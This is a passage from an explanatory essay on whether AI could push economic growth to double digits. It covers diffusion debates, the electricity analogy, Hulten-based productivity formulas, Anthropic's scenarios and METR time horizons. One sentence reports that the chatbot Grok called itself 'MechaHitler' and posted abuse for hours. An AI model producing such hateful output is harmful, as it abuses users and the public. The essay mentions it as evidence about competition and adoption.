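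Baumol's cost disease calls the assumption about spending into question. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas adds a reason unrelated to price: people value some goods and services partly because a person provides them. Moll and Imas call these relational goods. Scarce physical inputs and "messy jobs" can also absorb spending. *The task is not the job* argues that a junior analyst's job won't necessarily disappear even if AI can do most of its tasks.

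History mostly supports them. Two centuries ago, the economist David Ricardo worried that machines would replace workers, yet the share of prime-age Americans with jobs is now near its record, set in 2000. Automated goods became cheap, and people spent the savings on services that needed workers. But *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, uses the same example and cautions that people might have spent the money on more automated goods instead. Baumol's theory predicts that the automated sector's share of spending will shrink, but it won't if people spend their savings that way this time.

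In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas uses an imaginary island to show how automation could leave too few buyers. The island's owners eat ten fish and ten coconuts a day and want no more. When self-operating nets replace the fishing crews, the workers move to the coconut groves, and cheaper fish may leave them better off. When an automatic harvester replaces them there too, they lose their wages, and the only remaining demand is for what the owners eat. This would stop growth in a real economy only if owners wanted neither more goods nor more investment. That seems unlikely, since the scenarios with the fastest growth consist largely of robots building more factories.

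How much people save matters more, because an economy run by machines grows in proportion to what it reinvests. In a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, automation brings annual growth of either 11.7% or 2.2%, depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%*.

Cyber incidents are a real danger but a less likely reason for growth to stay in single digits. Jones points out that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. But attacks would have to leave the economy 36% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been to cut average annual growth from 15% to 10%.

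The evidence on automated research is mixed. Korinek and colleagues model the US economy to 2030 and find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity in each of their three scenarios, because research still depends on physical tasks. They call this a likely lower bound because their model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. But growth in their extreme scenario still reaches 15% a year by 2030, with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work and no rapid progress in robotics. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) likewise conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research.

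Moll and Imas therefore overstate their case when they say that all five assumptions must hold. If AI took over office work fast enough, growth could reach double digits for at least a few years without full automation of the economy or an explosion in technology.

### If machines can do every task

Advocates of faster growth reply that the share of tasks no machine can do may fall towards zero. As s approaches 1 in the formula, the ceiling rises without limit. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and in their model growth explodes once machines can do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks from tasks that machines cannot do. The dispute about the next ten years is mostly over how soon machines will remove those bottlenecks.

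Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. If people permanently keep 5% of tasks, output still rises a great deal, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. In the slower of their two projections, though, growth over the next 75 years looks the same whether or not machines ever take over the last tasks. A forecast for 2036 therefore depends much more on how fast machines take over ordinary work than on whether people keep a few tasks forever.

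Much of that ordinary work is physical. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already do three quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, though mostly in limited settings. Robots and language models together can do tasks that make up about 80% of working time, which supports the advocates' view that few tasks are beyond machines in principle.

Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The rapid growth in *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins only once machines have taken over human labour, so it depends on much cheaper robots. AI might make prices fall faster by helping engineers design them. Otherwise, for growth to average 10% over the decade, AI would have to take over nearly all office work by the mid-2030s,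 and the people it displaced would have to become just as productive in other jobs almost immediately.

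## The case for slow diffusion

Companies could hand nearly all office work to AI by the mid-2030s only if they reorganised almost as fast as the technology improves. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, consider that implausible. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict as their median outcome that AI will transform the economy over decades, but they give no growth figure. They use "normal" to include transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. Economists who forecast very little growth from AI, such as Acemoglu, who estimates 0.07 percentage points a year, likewise assume that firms will hand over only a small share of work within ten years.

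### Four stages between a method and its effect

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to an economic effect into four stages, and think each stage has its own speed limits. The table is based on a talk Narayanan gave at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models, the technology behind chatbots | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
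| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of people working with and without the tool | Being able to do a task isn't the same as doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

Rapid progress at one stage doesn't carry over to the next. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in 2023, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that has no single correct answer, such as preparing a court filing.

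Learning from experience can also be slow outside the laboratory. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human in a few hours of playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through practice too, but a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers widened their tests gradually, over more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many industries to need a similar process of their own, because much of what an organisation knows isn't written down and privacy rules limit what it can share.

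They expect the longest delays where errors do the most harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods can fail in ways that are hard to notice. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

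The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that tools like sepsis predictors are relics of the 2010s. A hospital had to buy, approve and install them, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

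In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, by the American Medical Association. Most of the doctors surveyed used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with ChatGPT has adopted AI without a hospital committee's approval, as the reply says, but still makes the decision.

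### Trying a tool and relying on it

AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours involved it. That much use would raise labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that people produce about 25% more per hour when they use AI. At the same gain per hour, using AI for half of all working hours would raise productivity by 12.5%, so the effect on productivity depends far more on hours of use than on the number of users.

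People can also have access to a capability for a long time without using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which picks a suitable model automatically, use of the thinking models rose dramatically. Better design quickly removed a barrier that had looked like slow human learning, but changing how a hospital divides up its work is harder than redesigning a menu in an app.

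*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that AI is closer to smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, than to the personal computer. It also notes that surveys of individuals miss the AI that businesses build into their own systems. But its examples support fast adoption better than fast growth. Smartphones and social media mostly spread after the early 2000s, when productivity growth in the United States was weak.

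### Electric motors and computers

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 there was little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Around that time, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Paul David and Gavin Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003) puts electricity's share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

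Older factories drove their machines from a central steam engine or water wheel through heavy shafts and belts. At first, many owners used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafting, which left the building and the work unchanged. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor. Owners could then build light, single-storey factories, arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, and stop one department without stopping the rest. But scrapping a plant that still worked seldom paid, so most owners waited until electricity had become cheaper after 1914 and conditions for investment were good in the 1920s.

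In US manufacturing, total factor productivity (TFP), or output relative to inputs of capital and labour, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. In the private economy as a whole, TFP rose by 22% over the decade, or about 2% a year. Electrification therefore transformed factories, but growth in the whole economy stayed far below 10% a year.

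David and Wright also credit higher wages. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, which gave firms a reason to use workers more efficiently just as the new factories made it possible. The forty-year wait depended on coal-era buildings, electricity prices and immigration law as well as the technology, so there is no reason to expect AI to take exactly as long.

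Computers seemed to follow the same course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." TFP was then growing more slowly than during the Great Depression, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*. Economists came to call this the productivity paradox, or the Solow paradox. Paul David's *Computer And Dynamo* compared computers to electricity and argued that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only once the economy has reorganised around it.

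The productivity gains from computers came in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year, but they then faded. David and Wright, writing while growth was still strong, saw signs that another phase of faster growth was coming, but it never arrived. The parallel with electricity held for the delay, but the gains that followed fell short of what it implied.

Long delays in adoption are common across technologies. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn published a study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer technologies sooner. This average covers only the time a technology takes to reach a country. Chatbots reached most countries within months, so the remaining uncertainty for AI is how long firms will take to depend on it, which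 the average doesn't measure.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because the line dips and then climbs. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that an important innovation can seem to hurt productivity growth at first because firms invest in it and learn to use it before it raises their output.

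Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign its work around AI. Annual output falls from $10 million to $9 million with the same workforce, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The redesign is an investment, like a new machine, but official statistics mostly omit it. The ten workers then return to production, and the firm's annual output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity is now 15% above its starting level, but this overstates the improvement in technology because the statistics don't include the $2 million redesign as capital.

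Advocates of fast growth can therefore read weak productivity figures as the bottom of the J-curve, while sceptics can read them as evidence that AI isn't doing much. To tell which reading is right, economists would have to find out whether firms are paying for large reorganisations or only buying AI subscriptions.

### Whether AI can skip the reorganisation

The AI Futures Project doubts that firms will need much redesign. Its members write that AI is so general, and in some ways so similar to a person, that people can fit it into their work as easily as a lawyer consults a paralegal. But factory owners also fitted electric motors into existing layouts, and they gained little until they changed the layouts. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor report a similar problem with AI. AI tends to speed up steps that earlier technology had already made efficient, while the delays come from steps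 limited by regulation or other outside constraints.

The comparison with motors is weaker if agents can take over whole jobs or plan the reorganisation themselves. AI Futures Project expects AI to help factories convert to robots and governments cut red tape. It also rejects the idea that learning from the world must take decades. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the long development of self-driving cars may only show how inefficiently AI has learned from data so far.

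Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI, so a better design can't remove them. American air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. More intelligence would help draw up a plan to replace it, but agencies, airlines and legislators would still have to agree to the plan. AI companies seem to take these obstacles seriously, since OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models.

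Competition could also push firms to adopt AI faster. AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not the most careful. In 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its developer briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept using it.

With self-driving cars, the opposite happened. Waymo, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the conservative company, took the lead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and closed, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Competition probably speeds up adoption where mistakes do little harm, but it puts little pressure on courts, public schools or government offices, which rarely lose customers to a faster rival. Competition can also cancel out the time AI saves. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer filings, the case takes as long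 as before even though everyone works faster.

### Frey's verification tax

Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. Computers sped up calculation and access to information. A spreadsheet could pass on a wrong number, but its arithmetic was reliable, and a source found online was the same as the library's copy. AI produces the writing or code itself, and its mistakes can look right, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check its work. Frey calls this the verification tax. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court motion after opposing lawyers spotted citations in it that AI had made up.

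Whether AI helps at all depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief and AI drafts it in minutes. If the lawyer can check the draft in four hours, they get two and a half times as much done. If checking takes nine hours, the gain is 11%, and if it takes twelve, using AI is slower than writing the brief without it.

Frey cites studies with opposite results. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers, whose answers are easy to judge, by about 14%. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, long before agents could finish a day's programming unaided, so it is poor evidence of how much checking AI's work slows people down today.

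AI can also check work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that even unreliable AI is good at catching errors, which is why they approve of doctors asking it for second opinions. Accountability is harder to automate. One federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language by traditional research, and Frey expects AI's potential to stay limited until courts, insurers and regulators have settled such rules. Meanwhile, firms may worsen the shortage of checkers by hiring fewer of the junior staff who would have become experts.

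### Coyle on what people want

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) that a technology can work perfectly and still stop adding to growth. In the mid-19th century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of comfortable reading light. By the late 20th century they had to work less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. Yet electricity generation is only about 2% of UK GDP today, and printing 0.5%. The economy couldn't do without either, but they no longer drive growth because people already have the light and books they want.

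Coyle expects AI's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, and value to move to trust and human relationships. In this account, future growth depends on problems that people still want solved, and few economic studies of AI address what the higher productivity will be for. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) observes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that AI has so far given most people no really tangible new goods, only things like amusing pictures and a better Google search.

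This is the demand-side version of Baumol's argument, and it implies a limit on how long AI can drive growth more than on how fast. People gained a great deal from light while it was getting cheaper. If AI leads to medicines or energy sources that people badly want, as Coyle thinks it might, growth could be rapid for years before demand is satisfied.

### What the view claims about capability

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow even if its capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They wrote in 2025 that neither the disappointment over GPT-5 nor a sudden breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. That November, they and three *AI 2027* authors signed a joint statement published in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore the best human experts on the benchmarks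 developers were using at the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor have nonetheless made some predictions about AI capability, and several look too cautious. The joint statement described near-future AI as a tool that couldn't work on its own for long periods. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote of mounting evidence that agents can do so on certain kinds of tasks. Both sides also expected that AI still wouldn't discover new science independently in early 2029, but it has already produced major new results in mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

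These misses don't refute an argument about diffusion, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that its opponents are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But the argument depends on AI falling short of people in some respects. The joint statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, including adapting to new situations, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade. They also think they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Their three co-signatories from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as median dates for strong AGI when they signed the statement.

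## How much work AI will take over: one formula, three sets of inputs

Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate how far AI will spread. Most economists who make such estimates use the same short formula, but their answers range from a barely measurable effect to a transformed economy. The formula has only four inputs, so it is easy to see which assumptions they disagree about.

### Hulten's theorem

The formula comes from Acemoglu (2025), *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, and rests on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of all spending and its cost falls by 10%. The economy can then make everything it made before with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%. Hulten showed that adding up the percentage cost savings, each weighted by its task's share of spending, gives the gain for the whole economy. The calculation can ignore how workers and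 money move between industries afterwards. In an efficient economy, a worker adds about as much value in one job as in another, so small moves hardly change total output.

For AI the calculation is:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where firms use it × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

The formula includes labour's share because AI saves workers' time, not the cost of the buildings and machines they use. In Acemoglu's version, AI can affect tasks worth $20 of every $100 of GDP. Using it is profitable in 23% of those tasks, worth $4.60. Labour makes up 53.5% of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of the labour cost, or 66 cents. TFP is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years.

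Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and get a result ten times as large. Korinek and colleagues, in their September 2026 paper for Anthropic, use a similar formula for three scenarios of the US economy up to the start of 2030. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs and converts the results to annual rates.

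| | Tasks AI can affect | Share where firms use it | Saving | Labour share | Total TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Anthropic, modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
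| Anthropic, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

Anthropic gives its savings figures as natural logarithms, so a value of 0.30 means that a worker or machine gets 35% more done for the same money. A value of 0.45 means 57% more, and 0.80 means 123% more.

Acemoglu's forecast differs most from Aghion and Bunel's in the share of tasks AI can affect, by a factor of three. The share of those tasks where firms use AI widens the gap by another factor of 2.2, and the saving per task by 1.5. Anthropic's modest scenario reaches almost the same total gain as Acemoglu's forecast, but in six years instead of ten. Its extreme scenario has about twice the total gain of Aghion and Bunel's forecast because the saving per task is twice as large and the differences in the other inputs roughly cancel out.

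The three Anthropic scenarios differ about equally in all three AI inputs. Going from the modest scenario to the extreme one multiplies the affected tasks by 2.5, the use of AI in them by 3 and the saving by 2.7, which together make the gain twenty times as large. The effect can therefore go from negligible to enormous without an extreme assumption about any single input.

The annual average also doesn't show how late the extreme scenario's gain comes. By mid-2026 AI has added less than half a percent to TFP in all three scenarios, so nearly all of the 13.4% gain comes in the last three and a half years. In the final year TFP grows by 7.3%, compared with 1% without AI.

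### Where the inputs come from

Acemoglu's 20% figure for the tasks AI can affect comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. They gave the middle group, where AI could do 50 to 90%, a score of 0.5. Arnon (2025) writes in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast, that Acemoglu read that score as 50% of the work and left the whole group out. Arnon counts the group at 70% and gives more weight to the next group up. These changes double the share of the economy that AI can affect, to 40%.

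Aghion and Bunel take their 60% from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which gives much higher figures than studies of tasks. One task-based study they cite finds only 18.5% in rich countries. The 60% is also a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP.

Since then, researchers at Anthropic have measured what people use its AI, Claude, for at work. In late 2025, tasks with significant Claude use took up about 14% of working time across all occupations. Korinek and colleagues call this figure conservative because it gives half weight to tasks where AI only assists and ignores those with little use. If use had already reached 14%, 20% is probably too low for what AI can affect by 2034.

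The evidence behind the 23% is the weakest. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which found that at the prices of the time AI was worth adopting for only 23% of the relevant tasks at US firms. Aghion and Bunel object that the figure holds AI's cost constant for ten years. The share rises to about 50% if the cost falls by 22% a year, as the price of computing had been doing, and to 80% if it falls by 50% a year. The 23% is also a poor guide to language models, because a vision system has to be set up for one particular job, whereas the same chatbot can draft a contract and check a spreadsheet.

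Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI in about 10% of the instances of the tasks it affected. An instance is one performance of a task, such as the review of a single contract. They start from a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI, and lower that figure because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The affected tasks make up 14% of all work, and multiplying 14% by 10% gives 1.4% of all work. Acemoglu's inputs imply 4.6% after ten years, so AI use had reached almost a third of that level in about two years.

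The saving per task has probably changed most since 2024. Acemoglu averaged the 14% productivity gain in the customer support trial that Frey cites with a gain of about 40% for writers who used ChatGPT. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrow. For the support staff, they used the gain after three months, which was about 25%. Both papers treat a rise in productivity as an equal percentage cut in labour costs. This slightly overstates the saving, since getting 40% more done per hour cuts the labour cost of each piece of work by 29%.

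These trials tested AI from 2023 or earlier, which suggested text or code for a person to use. With an agent that does a day's programming alone, a person only has to give instructions and check the work, so the saving can be much larger.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's estimate with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. In both, the tasks AI affects account for 18 to 20% of wages. But experiments show people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. Using the higher figures, Adhikari estimates that AI would add 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points to annual growth. That looks too high for a change in speed alone. A task done ten times as fast costs 90% less, and replacing the 27% cost saving in Acemoglu's formula with 90% raises the result only from 0.07 to 0.22 points a year.

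Usage data also overstate the gains from AI, because people bring it the tasks it is good at and may check the results after the conversation ends. Korinek and colleagues therefore start from about a quarter of the gain that another study estimated from Claude conversations, which is in line with results from trials and from firms at the frontier of AI use.

Even with those cautious savings, the formula implies that AI had raised US TFP by 0.25 to 0.4% by mid-2026, around half of what Acemoglu expected for the whole decade. This gain is calculated from usage, and no one has measured it in national statistics, but it suggests his forecast is too low.

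### Penn Wharton, the OECD and Goldman Sachs

In the Penn Wharton forecast, Arnon keeps the 23% and assumes that AI saves 25% of labour costs now and 40% in later decades. Arnon bases the adoption timetable on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each used by 40 to 50% of workers ten years after its launch. AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, but growth falls back almost to its old rate once firms run out of tasks worth handing over to AI.

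The OECD estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, from *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), also accounts for how industries buy from one another. A year later, OECD economists put the range for the United States at 0.3 to 0.7 points, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity?* (2025). Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 points a year of labour productivity growth is comparable to Anthropic's substantial scenario.

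### Anthropic's three scenarios

All three scenarios start from the estimate that AI was used in 1.4% of work in mid-2026. In the modest scenario, the share reaches 4% by the start of 2030, doubling about every 28 months. In the substantial scenario, it reaches 12% by then, doubling about every 14 months, and in the extreme scenario it reaches 30%, doubling about every nine to ten months.

Korinek and colleagues also assume different effects on workers in each scenario. In the modest scenario, AI does half of its work alone and assists people with the rest, and one new task for people appears for every two that AI automates. In the substantial scenario, AI does 75% of its work alone and one new task appears for every four automated. In the extreme scenario, AI does 90% of its work alone and no new tasks appear.

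| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, above the path without AI | – | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above that path | – | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above that path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
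| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Cognitive workers here are people in management, professional, sales and office jobs. In the extreme scenario, their wages are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while everyone else's are 34% higher, because cheaper office work raises demand for builders, nurses and electricians. Workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all the additional income.

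Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts GDP at $44.4 trillion in 2025 prices in the most extreme of its three scenarios. This matches the $44 trillion that Jack Clark cited in October, so his figure describes that scenario. The company's economists have not assigned that scenario a probability.

GDP rises by 32% in this scenario, although TFP rises by only 13%, because the work that AI takes over needs machines instead of people. Firms build data centres and other capital until they have 56% more than they would without AI. Nearly half of all income goes to capital over this period, so the extra capital raises output by roughly 24%, using the same growth accounting as for labour productivity. Higher unemployment lowers output by about 5%. Multiplying 1.13 by 1.24 and 0.95 gives 1.33, or a 33% rise, close to the model's 32%.

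This investment is the least plausible part of the scenario. In the model, capital is normally worth about three and a half times a year's GDP, so a 56% increase would add about $66 trillion of data centres, machines and buildings. Firms would have to build nearly all of this in three and a half years, spending about half of GDP every year on top of normal investment.

Korinek and colleagues acknowledge assuming more capital than saving at historical rates would provide. They justify this by noting that investors worldwide finance computing and that data centres take only a year or two to build. Falling chip prices could also reduce the cost, but the model doesn't separate computers from other capital. If capital responds less readily to higher returns, the capital stock rises by 34%, which still requires about $39 trillion, and GDP rises by 21%. Growth of 15% by 2030 therefore looks out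 of reach even if AI becomes as capable and as widely used as in the extreme scenario.

According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed a draft considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understates what the data already show. Because the scenarios share a starting point, they hardly differ before 2028. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*).

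### What US adults expect

In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs. One question was when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. For routine emails and documents, 53% answered that it already could, and 24% said the same of building and maintaining a software product. A majority (52%) expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39% expected it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by then. Another 40% thought it would never make one.

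The median respondent expected AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it can do. They also expected AI to cut the time a suitable task takes by about a third. Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question. The median results were 5.3% growth in the year to 2030 and 4.6% unemployment, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents, growth ranged from 3 to 10%.

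Nobody in the survey forecast growth directly, and the result depends heavily on how the pollsters asked about AI's capability. Based on answers about the eight tasks, the typical cognitive worker expected AI to be able to do 71% of knowledge work by 2030. When asked about their own working hours, they put the share at 27%, which would make the gain in TFP less than half as large.

### Where the formula stops working

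Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes. The error is modest in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where simple multiplication gives 14.4% and the full model 13.4%, but it grows with the savings. In the earlier example of machine-made things and personal care, half of all spending went to goods whose price fell tenfold, and the economy became 2.3 times as large. The formula gives a gain of only 45% (half of spending times a 90% saving). But an economy that needs 45% fewer resources for its old output can make 82% more with all of them, and it gains further by shifting towards the goods that became cheaper.

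Acemoglu's version also assumes a single, fixed saving, whereas Jones and Tonetti attribute the gains from automation to machines continuing to improve. Anthropic's extreme scenario accounts for this improvement by increasing the saving every year, but its modest scenario doesn't.

The formula counts cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, but it can't count new drugs or other new products. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu for claiming to cover AI's whole effect on the economy while leaving out the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel say that their use of the formula leaves out discoveries too, but they also make a second estimate from history. European labour productivity grew 1.3 points a year faster in the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War, and the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s added 0.8 points in the United States. Those figures include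 new products as well as cheaper tasks. The computer figure is only a little higher than the 0.68 from the formula, but the electricity figure is almost twice as high.

In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) include AI's effect on innovation in their estimate. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe, according to *Distinguished Visiting Speaker*, MS2Discovery's announcement of a talk on the paper. Counting innovation therefore doesn't by itself produce double-digit growth. But the estimate extrapolates from recent investment in software and research, so it wouldn't capture a sudden acceleration.

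Anthropic's scenarios also leave out robots, which is the main reason they end in 2030. In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of workers. If AI took over all of their work and saved as much per task as in the extreme scenario, TFP would rise by about 30%, or 2.7% a year over ten years, before counting additional capital. A larger gain would require bigger savings per task, capable robots or faster discovery, all of which depend on how quickly AI improves.

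## Whether AI capability is growing exponentially

The best-known evidence on how quickly AI is improving comes from METR, a nonprofit research group. METR estimates how long a software task each AI system can complete and plots that length against the system's release date. The plotted lengths have risen exponentially since 2019. The plot helped build support for slowing AI development, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share the plot often imply that AI may soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers.

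METR was more cautious in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the first plot. METR wrote that capabilities were clearly growing very rapidly in some sense, but that it was unclear what this meant for the real world. AI systems at the time still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance.

### How METR measures a time horizon

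A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the definition of length used here, which is how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI works. The AI usually takes several times less.

The January 2026 version, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are as simple as looking up a fact, and the longest take a person up to 30 hours. The method has five steps:

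1. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt each task against the clock, typically four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of tasks it lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the system's chance of success at each task length.
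4. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the 50% time horizon. METR reads off an 80% horizon in the same way.
5. METR plots the horizon against the system's release date.

The curve in step 3 has this formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

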